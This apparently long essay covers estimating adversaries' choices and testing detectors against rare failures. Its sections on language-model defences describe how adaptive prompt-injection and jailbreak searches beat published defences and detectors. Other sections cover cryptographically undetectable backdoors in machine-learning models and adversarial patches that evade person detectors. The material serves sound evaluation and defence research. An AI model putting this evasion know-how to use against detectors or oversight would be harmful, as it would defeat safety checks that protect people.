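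A Bayesian treats a probability as a degree of belief, and so can in principle assign one to an adversary's choice. One can be 70 per cent confident that an opponent will take the north route, just as one can be 70 per cent confident of rain. Kadane and Larkey (1982) applied this view to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Isaac Levi, in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises their position as follows. Players should choose whatever has the highest expected utility, given their own probabilities for the other players' moves. No rule of Bayesian rationality determines those probabilities. Whether the others are rational, and what they want and believe, are questions of fact that players should judge using all the evidence they have.

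The game theorist John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that Kadane and Larkey were discarding important information, namely that the players are rational and expect one another to be. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

That advice would have helped the site with three routes, which kept a weight of 0.70 on the north after strengthening it and so ignored intruders' preference not to be caught. Kadane and Larkey's position allows that preference to be used as evidence like any other. But it would also permit the site's mistake, because it sets no procedure for turning knowledge of an opponent into weights.

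### Deriving the weights from the adversary's own decision

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed such a procedure. David Banks had served on the 2008 review committee, and the method produces the adversary's choice as an output, as the committee had asked. The defender models the decision from the attacker's side, admits to being uncertain about the attacker's aims and beliefs, and calculates how likely each choice is to come out best. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe the version in which the attacker sees the defence before choosing. If d is the defence and a is the attack, the weight on a is

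P(a | d) = the probability that a is the attacker's best choice when the defence is d

The probability that an attacker will choose a particular attack comes from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. To estimate it, a computer draws one set of aims and beliefs from the range the defender considers possible, finds the best attack for an attacker who has them, and repeats this many times. The probability of each attack is the share of draws in which it was best.

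With only four kinds of intruder, the three-route case needs no simulation. Suppose the defender believes that half of all intruders study the sensors and can use any route. Another fifth always go north because it is the shortest way and they know nothing about sensors. The remaining intruders have equipment that confines them to the east or the west. Before the improvement these groups produce the published weights exactly, because the informed intruders also go north, where detection is lowest. With the second sensor in the north, the forecast changes:

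| Kind of intruder | Share | Route before | Route after | Detection probability after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, free to choose | 0.50 | North | East | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.20 | North | North | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Confined to the east | 0.20 | East | East | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Confined to the west | 0.10 | West | West | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| All | 1.00 | | | | 0.68 |

The site should therefore expect an average of 0.68 from the northern sensor. Suppose that for the same money it could instead raise detection to 0.75 on both the north and east routes, giving an average of 0.755 whether or not the informed intruders can move. The northern sensor looks better with the fixed weights, at 0.83, but the site should choose the two-route defence if the intruders can move.

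Publishing this forecast would not make it false, because the informed intruders respond to the sensors, and the forecast already includes that response. The model would have to account separately for an attacker who responded to the forecast itself, like the one who picks the middle of a ranking.

The result depends heavily on the share of informed intruders. Let that share be s, and let the uninformed make up the rest of the 0.70 who originally went north. The average with the northern sensor is then 0.83 − 0.3s, and dividing the money is better whenever s exceeds 0.25. Informed and uninformed intruders both went north under the old defence, so the record of past intrusions, however long, would look the same for any value of s. The site would need other evidence to estimate s, such as intelligence about how intruders prepare.

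The defender also has to assume something about how an attacker decides. In the standard model, attackers choose the option with the highest expected utility by their own estimates. Banks and colleagues permit other rules, and mixtures of them, so an analyst could give one-third probability to each of three ways of thinking. When neither side sees the other's choice, the defender must also estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, stop where the defender has no more information. They may then use a distribution meant to express ignorance, but its probabilities depend on how the analyst lists the options. If there are three routes and one is in the east, equal weights give the east one-third.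 If the analyst splits the eastern route into a gate and a fence, the east gets one-half.

*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) warns that adversarial risk analysis models can grow exponentially, and that the defender's model of the attacker's decision is typically exponentially large as well. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to threats from within an organisation. It nevertheless presents the method as an improvement on game theory, which assumes too much shared knowledge, and on conventional risk analysis, which cannot represent an opponent's strategic thinking.

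Adversarial risk analysis is closer to Harsanyi's approach than the dispute of 1982 suggests. Harsanyi had developed a theory of games in which each player has a private "type" that determines what the player wants and believes. Banks and colleagues prove that when the attacker sees the defence first, adversarial risk analysis recommends the same defence as Harsanyi's theory, provided the defender's beliefs about the attacker match the probabilities of the types. But Harsanyi's theory assumes these probabilities are common knowledge between the players, while adversarial risk analysis treats them as the defender's own opinion. The northern sensor is a better choice than the divided improvement only if the defender judges s to be below 0.25.

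### The adversary's choice and the sensor's response

An intruder's chance of being detected depends on how likely the intruder is to choose each strategy a, and on p(a), the probability that the sensor detects an intruder using it. Testers can estimate p(a) by repeating the same crossing, but they can't estimate the probability of each choice this way, because they can't make an adversary take the same decision thirty times under the same conditions.

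The dispute is almost entirely about the intruder's choice. Banks and colleagues call its probability the hardest quantity to obtain. They leave the outcome of a given pair of defender and intruder choices to conventional risk analysis, which they consider a mature field. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also treat the probability of attack as the hard part. Even Brown and Cox build their main example on success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 that both sides accept.

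The 2011 report on nuclear weapons sites is a partial exception, since its Summary refers to probabilities of success. The National Research Council's Executive Summary omits "of success", so it could also cover the probability that an adversary adopts a strategy. But even "probabilities of success" covers far more than a sensor's performance. An attack's success depends on detection, delay and armed response together, and the committee was asking for a comprehensive basis across all strategies. A site can lack that basis and still have a sound estimate of how often one sensor detects one kind of crossing.

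The two probabilities are easy to separate only under the earlier rule that a strategy includes everything the intruder controls. An attacker in one of Brown and Cox's examples, like the intruder who waits for rain, strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker waits for better odds than an impatient one, so "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" differs between them even against identical defences. Including the time of attack in the strategy removes this difficulty.

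Brown and Cox also show what can happen when an analyst leaves something out. In their invented records, attacks of type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, which suggests strengthening the defences against A. The attackers know that some of them are elite and some ordinary:

| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
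| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Type B works better for both groups. Type A has the better overall record only because elite attackers used it for 1,000 of their 1,011 attempts. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, which succeeds about twice as often as A does for each group. The overall figures of 46 and 11 per cent depend on the attackers' past choices as well as the defences, just as a pooled sensor rating depends partly on the testers' choices.

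## How far do results from fixed tests and from adaptive attackers differ?

A pooled rating does little harm if the hardest strategy to detect is only slightly harder than the rest. Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems have tried to measure the difference by testing a defence in two ways. A fixed test uses attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack in response to the defence. Comparing the two success rates isolates the effect of adapting only if both tests use the same system, cases and number of tries. Published comparisons often fail at least one of these conditions.

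### Defences for language models

Developers defend language models against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material, such as an email, that the model will read while working for someone else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, from a set that included automated search and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

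That headline result compares new results with those in the original papers, but the test cases sometimes differed. Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses email, calendars and other tools for a user while an attacker tries to divert it. They ran one fixed attack and one adaptive search against the same combinations of defence and model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models from 2025.

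| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

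The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Adaptive success ranged from 47 to 81 per cent. A developer who relied on the fixed attack could not have told a good defence from a useless one.

Both tests used the same system, but the other two conditions are doubtful. The adaptive search ran on 80 cases, and Nasr and colleagues do not state whether the fixed attack ran on the same ones. The search could also try up to 800 times on each case and needed only one success, whereas the fixed attack was a single template. An attacker who learned nothing from earlier tries, but had a 1 per cent chance on each of 800 independent tries, would almost certainly succeed at least once. Some of the gap may therefore come from the number of tries.

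Four of the 12 defences are themselves learned detectors, which raise an alarm if the text looks like an attack. After each try, the attacker could see whether the detector had raised an alarm and its confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the detectors, the search beat three of them at least 90 per cent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. PIGuard seems to have resisted more attacks because it also raised alarms at harmless text. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 per cent without a defence.

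Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 settings that both the participants and the search program attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69 per cent. The result of an adaptive test therefore also depends on the attacker, and a stronger attacker may find a larger gap between fixed and adaptive results.

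### A smaller gap, measured on different cases

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a much smaller difference. For each of seven existing defences, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack. On the model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7 per cent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

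Both tests used the same model and defences but different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because at least one fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. They acknowledge that this biases the smaller set towards vulnerable cases.

Selection of this kind can produce a gap even if the attacker does not adapt. Suppose 100 of the 420 cases are vulnerable, and a fixed attack succeeds on 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Overall, it succeeds on 92 of the 420 cases, or 22 per cent. If testers then ran the same attack on 40 of the vulnerable cases, they would expect it to succeed on about 60 per cent of them.

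These figures are invented, but the published results give a reason to take the problem seriously. On the undefended Qwen model, each of the 40 cases was included because at least one fixed attack had succeeded on it. The best single adaptive attack succeeded on only 57.5 per cent of them. Running the fixed attacks against each defence on the same 40 cases would show how much of the 20-point gap comes from adaptation. Until someone does so, the gap is a poor estimate of the effect of adaptation in either model.

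A comparison between defences on the 40 cases is sounder, because each defence faced the same six adaptive attacks. He and colleagues designed their own defence, which kept every attack's success rate below 10 per cent, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on the two models. The average on the undefended Qwen model was 32.1 per cent. Adaptive attackers therefore do not always succeed, at least with this much effort. The search adapted from Nasr and colleagues had 200 tries at each case, a quarter of its earlier allowance, and the defence has been tested only against attackers its designers chose.

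### Image classifiers under attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to resist attack, offers a cleaner comparison. It scores each model twice on a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The first score is ordinary accuracy. The second is accuracy when a program searches for a slight change to each picture that would make the model mislabel it.

An ordinary model on the list correctly labels 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures and 0.0 per cent of the attacked ones. The top-ranked model correctly labels 93.68 per cent of the unaltered pictures and 73.71 per cent of the attacked ones. The ordinary model is about a point better on unaltered pictures, so no number of random trials with them would have revealed which model fails completely under attack.

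RobustBench's standard attack runs a new search for each model and picture, but it always follows the same procedure. The leaderboard also lists lower accuracies found by other evaluations. These lowered the measured accuracy of one model from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent and of another from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. For the second model, the evaluators used general-purpose attacks and ran one of them with 30 restarts. Four defences at the bottom of the list, published in 2019 and 2020, label about nine in ten ordinary pictures correctly, but their accuracy under attack is below 2 per cent.

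The newest models on the list date from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews all 186 attack-resistant models in four RobustBench rankings. The 98 models in the ranking just described averaged 87.49 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 53.44 per cent under attack. Thirty models that classify larger photographs averaged 73.12 per cent without attack and 46.69 per cent under attack.

Training the models to resist attack also made them worse on ordinary images. Bunzel found that they scored on average 7.59 points lower on the small pictures and 8.52 points lower on the photographs than conventionally trained models of the same or similar design. An intrusion detector with the same trade-off would catch more prepared intruders but miss more unprepared ones. Whether a site should accept that depends partly on which intruders it expects, and therefore on the disputed probabilities of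 an adversary's choices.

### From image files to cameras

An intruder in front of a camera has less control over the image than an attacker who can set every pixel in a file, and several studies found that attacks are much weaker in the physical world. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital attacks reduced the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. When the same attacks were printed and placed in front of a camera, confidence fell only to 0.90.

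Digital tests may not identify the most dangerous attack. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared several attacks on a detector that finds vehicles from the air. The attack that worked best on digital images was not the best in physical trials.

Complete products can also be harder to fool than laboratory models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial driving systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected, possibly because commercial systems commonly have a form of spatial memory.

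A perimeter camera also gets more than one chance to detect an intruder. At ten pictures a second, it takes a hundred during a ten-second crossing. If an attack caused a miss in 95 per cent of pictures, and the misses were independent, the intruder would go undetected in all hundred only 0.6 per cent of the time. But successive pictures of one person are much alike, so misses will tend to occur together, and the real chance of going undetected could be far higher.

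Distance, angle and light also matter. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 printed attacks on person detection at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light, producing 540 frames. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the people present and makes fewer false detections. A low score under attack generally means more missed people, although average precision is not a detection probability. It rose from about 60 to 85 per cent as distance increased, and the attacks also weakened in brighter light.

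These findings are less reassuring for a site because distance can also hurt the detector, as *AdvSerial* (2026) found in tests of five pedestrian detectors of the kind used on fixed roadside cameras. In the tests, a person walked from 5 to 30 metres away, in good and poor light, with and without the attack. Under attack in good light, two of the detectors mostly stayed below the confidence needed to count as a detection, and a third was right only sporadically. The other two did better at close range but got worse at medium and long range. Poor light shortened the detectors' reliable range by 2 to 5 metres even without an attack, and the attack shortened it further.

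The two studies used different attacks, cameras and distances, so they do not contradict each other. They show that an engineer cannot assume a longer view or an awkward angle will protect a detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) notes that most earlier physical tests of this type measured success only from the front. Its own tests of defended detectors covered a full turn of the body and several distances.

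An intruder may also have some choice of angle, distance and time of day. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, defended detectors scored 30 to 50 per cent lower within 30 degrees of the front than at other angles. Conditions that weaken an attack protect the site only to the extent that the intruder cannot avoid them.

In the larger, digital part of the same study, Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 94,000 attacked images and reported both the mean score and the lowest over the attacks and detectors tried:

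| Defence | Mean average precision | Lowest average precision |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |

The means are within 0.6 points of one another, but the lowest scores differ by almost 15. Even these lowest scores come from attacks that targeted the detectors without accounting for the added defence. The researchers found that attacks adapted to the defences could substantially bypass them.

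### Weak points without an attacker

A system can have reproducible weak points even if nobody planted them or searched that system for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

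The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times in a row. On that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Both figures come from the same models, questions and answers, so this comparison has none of the mismatches found in the language-model studies.

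Some fall in the score is inevitable when sixteen answers must all be right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right about 70 per cent of the time. It did so 92.4 per cent of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries succeeded raised its score only to 97.9 per cent, so it was wrong almost every time on those few questions.

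Because the failures are concentrated in a few questions, most questions are safe for ordinary users, but someone who wants the model to fail can choose the ones that will make it fail. The sensor with four strategies had the same kind of weakness.

Testing similar questions would not reliably have found these weak points. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave wrong answers to that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but to the other three in only 11 of 324. A tester who tried only those three would have had little warning of this weakness.

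The error rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the question set was complete, so the questions were hard for AI models in general but had not been adapted to those 16.

### The airport tests of 2015

Security checks that don't use a learned detector can also fail most of their tests. In June 2015, ABC News's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Government officials confirmed the result to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. If the tests were independent, three detections in 70 put the detection probability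 below about 0.11 with 95 per cent confidence.

It is less clear what sort of attacker this figure applies to. Fishel and colleagues called the testers a red team, meaning people whose task is to find ways past a defence. They also quoted a 2013 remark by a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, describing red-team members as "super terrorists" with exact knowledge of its procedures.

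John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests, gave Congress a different account that November. In *TSA*, Roth (2015) said the testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training" and worked at eight airports, whereas ABC had reported dozens. His account is more authoritative. If it is right, the checkpoints did badly against people with no particular expertise, and we can learn little from the result about how much more a skilled attacker would gain by adapting.

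The tests also covered the whole checkpoint rather than a sensor alone, according to Roth, who attributed the failures to technology, procedures and human error. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) adds that the tests included automated target recognition software.

We cannot tell from the 67 failures in 70 tests how far a routine test overstated the checkpoints' performance, because no matched figure from random trials is public. A matched figure would need the same checkpoints, similar hidden items, and testers who did not try to find a weakness. TSA classifies the validated results, and any comparison of them, as secret.

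### One try at a fence

The most important difference between attacking a language model and attacking a perimeter is what happens after a failed attempt. Someone attacking a language model can usually try again. In the AgentDojo tests, the search typically needed between 13 and 110 tries before its first success, depending on the model and defence. An intruder who sets off a perimeter alarm on the first try may meet armed guards before making a second.

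The human competition shows that how strong a defence looks depends on the number of tries. Participants beat every challenge, but the share of individual submissions that succeeded against a defended model ranged from about zero to 44 per cent. For one combination of model and defence it was 2.1 per cent. If every submission independently had that chance of success, a hundred of them would include at least one success 88 per cent of the time.

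However, an intruder who crosses only once may have practised beforehand. The 2.1 per cent includes beginners' submissions and experiments, and a participant who had found something that worked could expect to do much better the next time. An adversary able to rehearse against a copy of a site's detector would also make their failed attempts before the real crossing. Whether to include such practice in the strategy set may depend on whether anyone can buy the detector or it exists only at the site.

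Rehearsal would still be an imperfect guide. The printed attacks that reduced confidence only to 0.90 had looked much stronger on a computer, and a site's light, distances and camera may differ from the rehearsal's. The intruder would also get less feedback at the fence than attackers who could read a detector's confidence after every try. A 90 per cent success rate against language-model defences therefore cannot be used to estimate the success rate against a perimeter camera. But the vision results do give a site reason to doubt that its detector will perform as well against a prepared intruder as it did in ordinary trials, even if the intruder crosses only once.

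## Can rare inputs that an adversary selects be found by sampling?

A site that doubts its detector could test it more. This need not be expensive for a learned detector, because a computer can run it on millions of stored or simulated pictures without anyone crossing a fence. Whether more testing would find the input an intruder will use depends on why the earlier tests missed it.

The input may just be rare, meaning that the test distribution occasionally produces it but has not done so yet. A long enough series of random trials will eventually include it.

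The test distribution may never produce the input an adversary chooses. If every test participant wears the site's overalls, other clothing has a frequency of zero, and testers will learn nothing about it from even a billion more trials unless they change the distribution. For a similar problem with language models, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in use. Inputs that were excluded then become possible, though usually very rare. If testers set the 20 binary features from the earlier example at random, each combination would appear about once in a million trials.

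An input may also lie within the test distribution and still be practically impossible to find, even with the detector and a good search program. Cryptographers have shown how to build models that fail on such inputs.

### How many random trials a rare failure needs

Call an input a failure if the detector misses it, and let e be the share of failures under the test distribution. This share is one minus the average detection probability. The chance that n independent trials all avoid the failures is

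(1 − e)^n

If e, the fraction of inputs that cause a miss, is one in a million, thirty trials will include no such input 99.997 per cent of the time. The probability of n trials without a miss is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on e of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on e | Chance of at least one failure if e is one in a million |
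|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 95% |

The NRC guide's twice-yearly tests require a site to make sixty performance crossings of a segment each year. At that rate, the site would need about 50,000 years to make three million crossings.

Simulation is faster, but it can run into the same problem. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Their typical trained controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Even 300,000 random attempts, more than the training had used, would have a 6.5 per cent chance of producing no falls.

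Random trials also don't show how the failures are distributed. As with the four-strategy sensor, a detector can have a good average and still miss one strategy every time. For a given average detection rate, the chance of catching every input in three million random trials is the same whether the failures are concentrated in one strategy or spread evenly over all of them.

### Failures that only a key can find

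In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. They prove that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering an input. To anyone without the key, the model looks honestly trained.

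Their first construction can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can run the model on any input but cannot read its internal numbers. Even a tester who can also run the original, honest model would need an infeasible amount of computing to find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes a secure digital signature scheme, which produces signatures that anyone can check but nobody can feasibly forge without the key. A tester who found a difference would in effect have forged a signature.

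Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the second construction remains undetectable even if the tester has the model's complete description and its training data, but only for two simple types of network. The proof for one type assumes that no efficient program can solve a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, and the proof for the other assumes the same about a problem called Sparse PCA. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and an efficient method for solving either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

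Random trials and directed searches would find no failures in a detector with such a backdoor, just as they would find none in a sound detector. The holder of the key would not need to search. The difficulty of finding a failure therefore depends on who is looking, and even a long search that finds nothing gives a tester little evidence that a supplier who planned a failure could not trigger it.

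The proofs show that someone can build such a model on purpose, not that honest training produces one. If a site trained its own detector and its best search finds nothing, an outsider with a similar search may do no better. A site that bought its detector has to consider whether it trusts the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor, such as verifying the training process or adding random noise to each input. The noise helps only if the defender knows how large the hidden alteration can be.

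### Why a rare failure can be close at hand

An image that causes a one-in-a-million failure often doesn't look very different from an ordinary image, for geometric reasons.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose that testers add random noise by changing each number by an independent amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures, in 150,528 dimensions, is typically s times the square root of 150,528, or about 388s.

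Now suppose that the boundary between pictures that raise an alarm and pictures that do not is flat near this one. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has. As Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, the distance d to the boundary therefore follows directly from the error rate in noise:

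d = −s Φ⁻¹(e)

Here Φ⁻¹(e) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share e of the probability below it. When e is one in a million, this point is −4.75, so the boundary is 4.75s away. An attacker who moves the picture straight toward the boundary has to change it only about an eightieth as much as typical noise does. Noise almost never crosses the boundary because it is spread over 150,528 directions, and only movement in one of them brings the picture closer to the boundary.

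| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09s |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s |

Making random failures a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, moves the boundary only 26 per cent further away. An engineer who saw the thousandfold improvement in test results might greatly overestimate the gain against an attacker.

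Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image classifiers. They found the noise level at which each model mislabelled 1 per cent of the noisy copies of a picture, then used a program to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 caused 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda picture to receive a particular wrong label. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the program found one at 0.189. When the program could look for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024.

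The flat-boundary assumption fails for some models trained on attacked pictures. In one such model, for small pictures of objects, the nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted. Another, for handwritten digits, became more resistant to small deliberate changes but no better at handling random noise, which a flat boundary would not allow. The one-in-a-million figure also extends the formula far beyond the 1 per cent error rate at which Ford and colleagues mainly tested it.

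A weaker result needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a model gets at least a share e of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −sΦ⁻¹(e) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender because any other shape puts errors closer to the typical noisy copy. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the original picture may be further from an error.

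It also depends on the noise being Gaussian, and pictures from a real camera are not Gaussian noise around a single original. A distribution is concentrated if every set containing a non-negligible share of the inputs, such as 1 per cent, lies a short distance from almost all inputs. Any model with a non-negligible error rate on such a distribution must then have errors close to almost every input. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is unclear whether real images are concentrated, and offers a method of measuring concentration from a collection of pictures. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) develops the same approach, in which the degree of concentration limits how robust any imperfect classifier can be.

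These distances measure changes to pixel values, and an intruder cannot adjust 150,528 values independently. A person in front of a camera could not produce most combinations of pixel changes, possibly including the smallest one that reaches the boundary. The geometry shows that rarity in random tests is poor evidence of distance from the boundary, but it does not establish that an intruder can reach it.

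### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers learn about rare failures without waiting for them to occur. They test the inputs most likely to fail, then correct the results for that selection.

Let Q(x) be the frequency of input x in the test distribution, and let V(x) be its frequency in a second distribution that favours suspicious inputs. The testers draw n inputs from V and estimate

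e ≈ (1/n) Σ [Q(x) / V(x)] × miss(x)

where miss(x) is 1 if the detector misses x and 0 otherwise. An input that V presents a hundred times too often receives a weight of one-hundredth, so on average the estimate is exactly right for Q.

For example, suppose an unusual type of crossing makes up one in a thousand of the test distribution, and the detector misses it 80 per cent of the time but misses nothing else, so the true e is 0.0008. In 200 random trials, the testers would have an 85 per cent chance of seeing no misses. If they instead give half of the 200 trials to the unusual crossing, they can expect 80 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 80 × 0.002/200 = 0.0008.

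The same 200 trials also show that an intruder who chooses the unusual crossing gets past the detector 80 per cent of the time. This figure does not appear in the estimate because the weights undo the effect of choosing inputs that fail.

Importance sampling requires V to give some probability to every failure that Q can produce, or the estimate will leave some of them out. V must also not make any important group of failures much too rare. If it does, the testers will usually see none of that group and underestimate e, but occasionally they will see one with an enormous weight and overestimate e. Inputs that Q never produces have a weight of zero, so importance sampling gives no information about them.

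### Learning where to look

To choose a good V, testers need to know roughly where the failures are, which is what the testing is meant to find out. A program could learn this from examples of failures, but the humanoid fell only once in 110,000 attempts, so there were hardly any. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using earlier versions of the same controller, which had fallen far more often during training, and in related ways. They trained a second network on those records to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall.

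To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting positions and runs the simulation from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. It repeats this with new batches until the humanoid falls. To estimate the failure rate, it uses the predictions to construct V and applies the usual weights. The researchers did the same for a simulated car, where a failure was a collision with a wall.

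| Simulated attempts needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, learned search | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, learned importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers. The last two rows give the number of attempts needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

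The learned search found a humanoid failure in about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing, but learned importance sampling made estimating the failure rate only 34 times more efficient. A search can stop at one failure, while an estimate has to cover all the different ways of failing in the right proportions. An adversary only needs to find one weakness, which can therefore be much easier than measuring how common weaknesses are.

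Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This typically took about 10,000 attempts to find a fall. For one controller it found none, because the controller had learned to handle those positions, though it still fell from others. The learned search has a similar limit, since records from earlier controllers will not help if the finished one fails in ways that none of them did.

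### Splitting a rare event into common ones

A good V for importance sampling is hard to construct when inputs consist of thousands of numbers. Multilevel splitting doesn't require V, but it does need a score that shows how close each input comes to causing a failure. A learned detector usually provides one. For example, if the alarm sounds above a confidence of 0.5, a person detected at 0.55 was closer to being missed than one detected at 0.95.

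*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to 10,000 inputs drawn from the test distribution. The program scores how close each input comes to failure, keeps the closest tenth, and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy in small random steps that respect the test distribution, rejecting any step that would leave the copy further from failure than the cutoff for that tenth. It repeats the selection, copying and moving until enough of the inputs are actual failures.

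If six rounds each keep one-tenth, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

None of the individual events is rare. If failures are ten times rarer, the program needs one more round, whereas random sampling would need ten times as many trials.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that judges whether two vehicles will collide. They used 500 statements about the network's behaviour, supplied by other researchers. Exhaustive mathematical checks had already shown that 172 of these had exceptions and 328 had none. Random sampling found no exception to 8 of the 172, even with ten billion samples. Splitting found exceptions to all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites a study that used splitting to estimate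 how often self-driving software with many parameters would fail.

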